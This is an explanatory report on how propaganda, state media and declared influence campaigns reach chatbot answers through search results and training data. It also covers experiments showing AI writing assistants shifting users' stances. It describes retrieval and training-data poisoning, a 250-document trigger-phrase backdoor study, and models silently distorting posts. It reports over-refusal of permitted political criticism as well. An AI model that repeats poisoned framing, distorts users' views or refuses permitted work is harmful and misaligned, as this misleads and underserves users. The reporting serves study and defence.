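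Mistral also gave inconsistent answers when asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral variously stated the capture as fact, attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, attributed it with a warning, and found no evidence for it. A user who asked once could not have known which kind of answer they had received.

GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Across 34 matched pairs of answers, at least one of these sites appeared in Claude's search results for 30 answers without the list and only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change, but 34 pairs are too few to rule out an effect. Sadeghi reports a similar result from NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, in which some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other Russian sources.

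### Larger audits and different measures

The largest test so far supports the lower estimates. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) presents software that automatically generates questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarizes the results for 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

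Other researchers have looked at citations instead of claims. In late 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the responses, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources", so the figure is likely to be higher than in normal use. Al Jazeera alone appeared 52% of the time, so the figure also depends heavily on counting the Qatari outlet as state-aligned propaganda, a classification that many journalists would dispute.

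A citation does not prove that the answer adopted the source's view, and Siskind found that answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to. Siskind attributes the citations to differences in access. State outlets usually make their articles free to read, while many commercial newspapers use paywalls or block AI crawlers. Siskind cites a study by the PR firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. Newspapers have good reasons to do this, but each one that does leaves chatbots with relatively more state media to choose from.

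The think tank Demos studied a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. About half of the answers refuted the foundation's claims, and 31% used its narratives without saying where they came from.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
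|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each raised in three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions on Kremlin claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Siskind | About 180 questions on three conflicts | Citing a state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
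| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a correction | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

These figures can all be right. A user is unlikely to get Kremlin propaganda from a leading chatbot for most questions about Ukraine, but the risk is considerable when the question is about an obscure claim that only Russian sites have covered.

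Most of these audits start with a claim or a list of outlets, so they would miss a slant that involved neither. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined how models frame the war, including their emotional language and choice of place names. It found that each model had its own stable leanings, which standard measures of factual accuracy did not detect.

### From a web archive into a model

Audits of chatbots that search the web cannot easily separate the effects of retrieval from those of training. A developer can block a site from search results at once, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. For *Pravda in the pipeline*, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) therefore looked at the training stage by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language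 Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

The increase is striking, but each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, and developers filter the archive before they train on it. To find out what a model had actually learned, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue the text. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the researchers could not test it on Pravda. They used older material instead:

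- Llama reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, Russia's state broadcaster, that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- Llama could not reproduce articles from a website belonging to Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that Meta has repeatedly removed, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
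- The archive had saved only empty shells of several pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms, because the sites load their text with a script that the crawler does not run.

The Doppelganger result shows that a page can be in the archive without a model learning it, or at least without memorising it. DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" therefore goes further than its evidence. Developers can also remove such pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions.

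In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that as few as 250 malicious documents could compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters by teaching them to react to a hidden trigger phrase. This is not a general change of opinion. The best evidence of such a change concerns ordinary state media in China.

### Six studies of state media

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues asked whether governments that control their press also influence AI models. They assembled 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material "state-coordinated media" and avoid the word "propaganda", which people sometimes use to attack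 media they oppose.

The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with one of these state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

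This is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but that figure compares copied text with pages from one website. A similar search for text copied from Wikipedia still gave a ratio of 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other parts of the web, where a filter based on a list of state outlets would miss them.

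Companies do not publish the full training data of their commercial models, so the second study tested indirectly whether it included state-coordinated media. The study gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of that media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This suggests that their training data included the material, but it doesn't show that the material changed their answers.

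The third study is the clearest causal test. The researchers further trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B on scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics, or on general Chinese web pages. Llama 2 13B is a small model that had seen very little Chinese text. They asked each copy 144 questions about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

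After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Unscripted news and general web pages moved the model in the same direction, but less. With 64,000 scripted articles, the change was obvious even in a single answer. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is, while the retrained one called it a democratic country.

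Because the researchers controlled the training, they can attribute the change in this model to the articles. They do not claim the same size of effect for commercial models. The scripted articles were among the last training data the model received, and later material tends to have more influence. The 6,400 articles would presumably have far less effect on a model already trained on a vast amount of Chinese text.

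**Chinese and English answers.** If Chinese state media influences commercial models, the effect should be stronger when people ask in Chinese. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that human raters could not tell which language each came from. Nine raters judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When an AI model judged the answers, the figures for four commercial models ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

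This experiment shows that the language of a question changes the answer, but it does not by itself show why. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China for reasons other than state control, and a model would learn from their writing too. The memorised phrases and the retrained Llama make state media a plausible cause, but the researchers could not train a version of GPT-3.5 without state media for comparison.

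The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% were for information or opinions. Some of the slant may therefore reach people who have never asked a chatbot about politics but who read what others used one to write.

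The last study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. Answers in the national language tended to favour the government more in countries with less press freedom.

This result is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in ways that could affect a model, such as how much text exists online in their languages. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. The pattern did not appear for questions about the United States or China, so models are not simply more positive in certain languages. It also remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English.

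Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six together. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size in any commercial model remains unknown, and the studies did not test whether readers changed their minds.

### The same tests on newer models

The commercial models in the Nature paper were obsolete by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated several of the tests. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that the findings held. GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers, this time across 38 countries.

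*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, covers ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They completed more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older models had, though some of this increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write answers up to four times as long, which gave them more chances to produce a match. Even so, there is no sign that the problem went away as models improved.

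### Lawful articles with no message to the reader

Suppose a student in Toronto asks an American chatbot, in Chinese, how China's legislature works. Years earlier, officials in Beijing scripted an article on the subject, and Chinese newspapers printed it for Chinese readers, as the law there allowed. Other websites copied parts of it, a crawler archived the copies, and a developer trained a model on them. The student gets an answer slightly more favorable to the legislature than the chatbot would have given in English. Nobody in China sent the student anything, and the developer did not intend to praise the legislature.

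The rules on messages hardly apply here. The answer defames no one, nobody paid for it, and it contains no fake recording. FARA's labelling duty does not apply because no agent in the United States distributed the article, unlike in the Clock Tower X case, where there was an American firm and a foreign client to register. A platform looking for coordinated fake accounts would find newspapers publishing under their own names. A law that required an intention to influence AI would also fail, since the researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of governments deliberately targeting language models in the past, though they expect governments to try in future.

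Sanctions on particular outlets come closer, because they apply regardless of what an article says. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that an investigation by Reporters Without Borders found most AI chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian state outlets. A developer could fix part of this by blocking the outlets' sites from its searches, but that would not remove an RT article that a model had already memorised, or copies of it on other websites.

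A government's restrictions on speech may also affect what chatbots refuse to write for people abroad. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The testers, in Australia, asked the models for political criticism of various governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of requests about freer countries. Some refusals cited laws against insulting a monarch, which do not apply to someone writing in Australia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

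A user can see a refusal, but the student in Toronto would have to ask in English as well, probably many times, to notice the slant.

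## 2025 and 2026: a declared foreign campaign aimed at chatbots tests the labelling law

Clock Tower X, an American firm working for Israel, promised in its contract to provide websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract is public because FARA requires registered agents to file theirs. The firm belongs to Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, and registered with the Department of Justice on 18 September 2025. The operators of the Pravda network, by contrast, have never declared what they want from chatbots, so researchers have to infer it.

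GPT is the type of model behind ChatGPT. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute think tank, took the clause to mean that Clock Tower X would build websites to influence how such models frame topics. The contract also required Clock Tower X to get at least 50 million views or other impressions a month, aim most of the content at young people, and place Israel's messages on Salem Media, a conservative Christian network where Parscale is also an executive.

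FARA should work well here. Unlike the Chinese newspaper articles that ended up in training data, this campaign has a foreign government behind it, an American agent, and web pages that the agent can label.

### How $6 million became $46.5 million

The first contract was worth $6 million and ran until the end of 2025, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). The money came through Havas Media Germany, part of a French advertising group. On 26 December, Clock Tower X filed a new agreement, which Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* described as an increase from $6 million to $9 million. But the $9 million seems to have been added to the first $6 million. Filings record $15 million in payments from Havas between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Guardian's *Fake US thinktank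 set up and funded by Israel* (2026).

The largest sum, $31.5 million, appears in a filing that Clock Tower X (2026) made in June. The filing lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October 2026. Adding the earlier $6 million and $9 million gives the $46.5 million that news reports usually quote.

Some of those reports misleadingly describe the whole amount as the price of influencing chatbots. The June filing lists every payment as "Digital Advertising" and does not list spending on the websites separately. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026) found in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* that Clock Tower X had passed $13 million to other firms, one of which ran a mass texting campaign. Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) describes the AI-written texts, which went to millions of phones under names such as Emma and Sarah.

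### From the foot of the page to the chatbot's answer

Clock Tower X has created about ten websites, each with its own theme. Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, Paxpoint presents Israel as seeking peace, and Fact Signal looks like a fact-checking service. Most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About*.

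Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reports that Market Brew, a company that models search engines and AI systems, worked on the content of the sites that Parscale's team designed. The team built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites. They concluded that AI platforms are most likely to pick up text that has solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Articles written this way would often contain little that a rule against falsehoods could prohibit. However, some of the articles make heavily disputed claims, for example that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations.

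The FARA label can disappear on the way from one of these sites to a reader:

1. Clock Tower X publishes an article on Allyvia. In a copy that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February, the label is at the very bottom, below the site's menu and copyright line. It states that the firm distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel" and refers readers to the Department of Justice.
2. The firm files a copy with the department. A list from the U.S. Department of Justice shows 16 filings of such materials by Clock Tower X in July 2026 alone.
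3. Someone asks a chatbot whether military cooperation with Israel is a good idea. The chatbot searches the web and finds the article. Depending on its design, it may read the whole page or only the passages that best match the question, and the label does not match the question at all.
4. The chatbot writes an answer in its own words. It may keep the article's argument and link to the page without mentioning the label.
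5. To find out who paid for the article, the reader has to open the link and scroll to the bottom.

The label is even less likely to survive if the article reaches a model through training data. Software that prepares web pages for training often strips out menus and footers, which may include the label. A model that has learned an argument from the article usually cannot cite it as the source, so the user may have no link to open.

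### Drop Site's test

In July 2026 Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether it was beneficial for the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites.

Drop Site News then asked five chatbots about the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini pointed out the site's connection to Israel. Perplexity and Copilot did not, although the label was on the page.

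This was a very small test. Drop Site reported asking each of five chatbots one question, and answers to the same question vary. A chatbot that mentioned Israel in half of its answers would have had an even chance of passing. The question also named the site, which could prompt a chatbot to describe it. Most users would ask about Israel or Gaza without having heard of Paxpoint, and the test does not show how often the three better chatbots would mention the label when asked such questions. It also does not show whether they had read the label or had found news stories about the campaign, which were easy to find by July.

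Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the investigation, includes Perplexity's reply. A spokesperson said that Perplexity gives people citations and links to several sources so that they can read the original text and reach their own conclusions. The links are better than nothing, but Perplexity exists largely to save people from reading the pages, and here the important information is in the part of the page that readers are most likely to skip.

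Drop Site also found the sites in the Common Crawl archive. The Guardian counted 294 appearances in the archive's July 2026 index. That is about one page in seven million, far fewer than the roughly 40,000 from the English-language Pravda site. Drop Site cites the experiment with 250 malicious documents to suggest that small numbers may be enough to influence a model, but that experiment tested hidden trigger phrases, not a model's answers about Gaza.

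### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 reporters found a second registered campaign. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank, but The Guardian could not find it registered as a legal entity anywhere. Piro, a New York media company, distributes the institute's reports for Israel's government advertising agency, again through Havas. The Jerusalem Post (2026) found two work orders for Piro in the filings, worth a total of $1 million, though the documents do not show how much of that was for the institute.

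Between 6 and 14 August the institute published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words. All but one of the headlines began with the kind of question people ask chatbots. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, the site had a file that makes its pages easier for language models to read, and a detection tool classified three articles as entirely AI-written. Such tools make mistakes, but few human researchers could have produced 73 reports in two days, as the institute did on 12 and 13 August.

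Piro's filings do not mention language models, according to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. But Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) cites evidence of the company's aim from its website, where it offers to write "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". FARA filings therefore showed the public who was paying in both cases, but they revealed the plan to influence chatbots only for Clock Tower X, whose contract happened to mention it.

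The reports are a good example of diffuse influence. Piro filed one of them, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Are Zionism and Judaism the Same Thing?* (2026), with the Department of Justice on 7 August. It begins by explaining that Zionism is a political movement and Judaism a religion and a people, which few readers would dispute. The Guardian found the slant by counting across the whole collection:

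- In 20 reports, the institute answers findings of genocide or apartheid by observing that no court has entered a verdict.
- In 55 reports, it attributes casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events". It applies this caveat to Israel's figures as well as Palestinian ones, which leaves the impression that little about Gaza is certain.
- In 88 reports, it cites the same study of antisemitic comments on European media outlets' Facebook pages, including in reports about land registration and the death toll in Gaza.

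Each of these remarks could be accurate and even reasonable where it appears. The slant comes from repeating them so often, and a chatbot that drew on several of the reports could reproduce that slant.

Every page has a FARA label at the foot. The institute also states that, because of its registration and funding, it does not describe itself as "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". After the first news reports, it added a page that acknowledged an earlier version had said it operated without external funding, but maintained that this was true at the time.

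Several chatbots soon began using the material. Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute when asked neutral questions. When The Jerusalem Post asked chatbots whether Israel's army was the most moral in the world, Perplexity relied heavily on the institute. Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok cited no sources.

Later in August, The Guardian asked ChatGPT for new research from the Hanover Institute. ChatGPT linked to four of the institute's reports but warned of "significant controversy" over who funded it, with links to the Quincy Institute's reporting. The warning apparently came from journalism rather than from the label. Readers benefit from such warnings only when reporters have noticed a site, and they noticed the Hanover Institute only after it had published 124 reports in nine days.

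### Parscale's defence and the missing data

The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reported in March 2026 that Parscale confirmed an attempt to influence chatbots and search engines but denied that it was a foreign influence campaign. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the newspaper, because the firm's filings already disclosed the websites and activities. He also argued that it is ethical to make sure AI systems have accurate information, given how much they now shape public understanding.

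He is right about the disclosure. Reporters know the client, the sums and the contract's wording largely because Clock Tower X filed them. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says that Israel hired the company to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record. Scott Stouffer, the founder of Market Brew, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that publishers can only make their facts "eligible" for its answers. Companies, charities and newspapers do much the same when they try to appear in search results. It would be hard to object to Israel doing this if readers could see that Israel was behind it.

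The evidence on whether the campaign works is mixed. Drop Site News analysed chatbot queries and training data, and disinformation experts who reviewed the analysis judged that the campaign was working. But the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of Parscale's sites. When Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites, none of them appeared in the answer. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data.

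These failures do not contradict Drop Site's results, since the citations it found were in Perplexity and Copilot, which neither of the other outlets reported testing. Chatbots use different search services and choose sources differently. An answer without a citation may also draw on the model's training data. According to Responsible Statecraft, Drop Site found that the training data of many chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, included Parscale's sites. This does not show how much the sites changed the chatbots' answers.

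Opinion polls are little help in measuring the campaign's effect. Axios notes that 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel in a 2026 Pew survey, up from 53% a year earlier, and Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) reports complaints in Jerusalem that "things have only gotten worse". The campaign has not reversed the trend, but the wars in Gaza and Iran affect opinion so strongly that a poll could not detect the effect of a small change in chatbot answers. It would be more direct to ask a chatbot the same questions many times, with and without the labelled sites in its search results, as GDI did on a small scale with pro-Kremlin sites. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Clock Tower X or the Hanover Institute.

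### What the label can and cannot do

Both American firms appear to have done what FARA requires. They registered, filed their contracts, labelled their pages and sent copies to the Department of Justice. A line below a copyright notice is arguably not the "conspicuous statement" that the statute requires. But hardly anyone opens the pages, and even a large banner at the top would mainly help those who do.

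Perplexity, which delivers the argument to the reader, has no such duty. FARA covers only those who act for a foreign principal, and Israel did not ask Perplexity to cite Allyvia. Perplexity's software found the page and selected it as relevant. Havas Media Germany does not have to file either, because the law treats it as a foreign principal rather than an agent. According to The Guardian, this means the public has to piece together the wider campaign from the filings of separate American contractors.

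Requiring chatbots to pass on labels would close part of this gap, but only for campaigns that have labels. The undeclared Russian and Chinese efforts have none, and their operators are unlikely to register. Even for a declared campaign, the label required by present law reaches only people who visit the publisher's page. Clock Tower X could comply fully, and someone who read Perplexity's answer about military cooperation would still not learn that Israel had paid for its top source.

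## 2025 and 2026: experiments on AI design choices and collective opinion

Clock Tower X can only publish pages and hope that chatbots use them, but the companies that build and run AI systems can change their outputs directly. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how such changes affect people's opinions, mostly using AI writing assistants and chatbots that argue.

The broadest study is by Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026), who imagined the "Improve my post" button that turns a cautious remark about AI into an enthusiastic one. They tested whether real models make such edits, calculated how the edits could spread through a social network, and traced one bias to a platform's instructions.

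### Edits that shift a post's stance

Tsirtsis and colleagues collected short Twitter posts and single-sentence arguments from websites, covering 13 contested topics. Each text came labelled as for or against. They had nine language models improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts, using a system prompt that told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Five automated classifiers then scored the stance of the original and rewritten texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

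In one post, a user supposed that trying to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly", and added the hashtag #feminist. A Llama model rewrote this as a proud statement containing the words "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. Both versions are feminist, but the edit replaced the irony with a much firmer commitment.

The main analysis left out edits that reversed the writer's opinion, because few users would publish them. Among the remaining Twitter posts, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved the average stance in favour of abortion rights, feminism, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. Most of the other models produced similar shifts. The edits may make hostile posts friendlier, which helps whoever the posts attack. Partisan bias is probably not the cause, since the average stance moved in favour of both Clinton and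 Trump.

The reversals were common enough to matter too. This table shows how often the classifiers placed a text on the opposite side after Gemma 3 12B or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had rewritten it:

| Topic | Gemma: against → for | Gemma: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
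| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these reversals are real. One user mocked a United Nations post about melting ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model missed the sarcasm and wrote a sincere warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction. Other reversals may be scoring errors, since the classifiers matched the human labels for only 82% of the posts on feminism. Random errors would not lean so heavily in one direction, but a classifier might make systematic errors by mistaking a cheerful tone for support. The study had no human judges, who would have settled which reversals were real.

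Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict its edits. The models' stated opinions and their edits were only moderately correlated (0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match). On atheism, the models expressed a favourable view when asked for a statement but tended to edit posts against it, so a regulator who tested them with a political questionnaire would have misjudged the direction of their influence on that topic.

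A developer can also change the bias very easily. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a sentence to Gemma's system prompt telling it to support conservative views, its bias in favour of abortion rights weakened, and stronger wording reversed it. A user who clicked the button would not have seen that sentence.

### Whether writers accept the changes

These tests used old posts, so no writer could reject an edit. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) let writers do so in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political propositions. An AI model wrote its own version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit that version until it reflected their opinion.

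Writers changed the AI's version only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. With AI help, the same writers seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points). The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the AI had a full paragraph to work from.

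Most writers had said that they did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. Warning them that it tends to do so did not reliably change how much they edited or which version they chose. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly help either. Having the model write several versions and automatically selecting the one closest to the writer's own stance cut the distortion by more than half. But writers then preferred the AI's version only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the correction, so a company that made this correction would be offering a product its users liked less.

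In a further test with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points more than the human-written ones. The gap was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted the writer's image most, and was not significant where the distortion was least.

Röttger et al. and Tsirtsis et al. found different kinds of distortion. If AI makes everyone sound more extreme, supporters and opponents of the dam move further apart, but the average may not change. If it makes everyone sound more favourable to the dam, the average shifts. The direction of the distortion can also depend on the task. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that neutral essays on whether money buys happiness were 68.9% more common among people who relied heavily on an AI model than among people without one.

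Writers who use AI may also change their own minds. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as they typed. The model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good in one group and bad in the other.

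People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in people's answers. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

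Jakesch and colleagues called this "latent persuasion" and pointed out that a model could have such a preference by accident, but their assistant was deliberately one-sided. Raters found that 86% of its complete suggestions supported the assigned side, a much stronger slant than a shift from 50% to 55% would produce. The survey also came right after the writing task.

A later study applied the method to more political questions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, these included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. The preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position.

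*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen even to people who read every suggestion critically. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Someone writing about the dam might approve three sound points about electricity and never consider the farms.

Laws about identifiable messages don't suit diffuse AI influence, because the user approves the text and publishes it as their own, so a court looking for the speaker would identify the user.

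### How a small bias can grow in a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread, to work out what happens when many people use the same tool. In the model, everyone has an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people read one another's posts and form a new opinion, a weighted average of their original opinion and what they read. The weight on the original opinion is their stubbornness, λ (lambda). If λ is 0.3, then 30% of each new opinion comes from the person's original view and 70% from other people's posts.

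The new element is an AI system that edits every post before others read it:

opinion in the edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is the strength of its pull towards that point. Suppose people's opinions of the dam average 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9. The pull is then 0.1, so the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. The average opinion expressed in the posts becomes 0.53, a one-off bias of 0.03.

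After one round, the average opinion is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. People write their next posts from this higher position and the AI edits those posts upwards again, so the average post rises to 0.549 and the average opinion to 0.534. The increases shrink each round because everyone keeps giving some weight to their original view, and the average opinion settles at about 0.557.

There is a shortcut if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The lasting shift is then the one-off bias multiplied by an amplification factor:

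(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] = 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 1.89

0.03 × 1.89 ≈ 0.057

The network has almost doubled the AI's bias, but the result depends heavily on stubbornness (λ). The lasting shift is 4.7 times the one-off bias when λ is 0.1, but only 0.6 times when λ is 0.6. The network amplifies this AI's bias only when λ is below about 0.47. Farmers who are losing their water are presumably more stubborn about the dam than people who live far away.

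Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users. They replaced the simple formula with curves estimated from Gemma's edits, and assumed that 60% of users let the AI edit their posts. On abortion, the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the highest result from many combinations of settings. This ratio can be large because the one-off bias was small, so it does not mean that opinion moved far. The shift itself was greatest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

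The simulations used a real network, but the simulated people in it took every edited post at face value, never learned to discount polished writing and heard nothing from outside the network. The results are good evidence that repeated small edits can add up, but weak evidence of how much they would add up on a real platform. Competition between AI companies might not cancel the effect, since models from different families mostly leaned the same way.

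### One guideline in X's instructions

X's "Explain this post" feature asks Grok to give readers background on another user's post. Because the feature's instructions to Grok are public, Tsirtsis and colleagues could run them through xAI's developer interface and change them. They chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, making three claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, classified every claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

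For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. The estimated support bias, which is the difference between the two rates of support, was 0.24, meaning that Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one. The plausible range was wide, from 9 to 38 points.

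The bias could have come from Grok's training data, its search results, the posts themselves or its instructions. To check whether the instructions contributed, the researchers removed their four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, one at a time, and repeated the test. Only one guideline had a significant effect on the bias. It told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring what others think.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

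A diffuse effect can therefore have an identifiable cause. The bias is visible only across many explanations, but it comes from a one-sentence guideline that a company wrote and can delete. In the dam example, the lean began with newspaper paywalls, so no one wrote an instruction that caused it.

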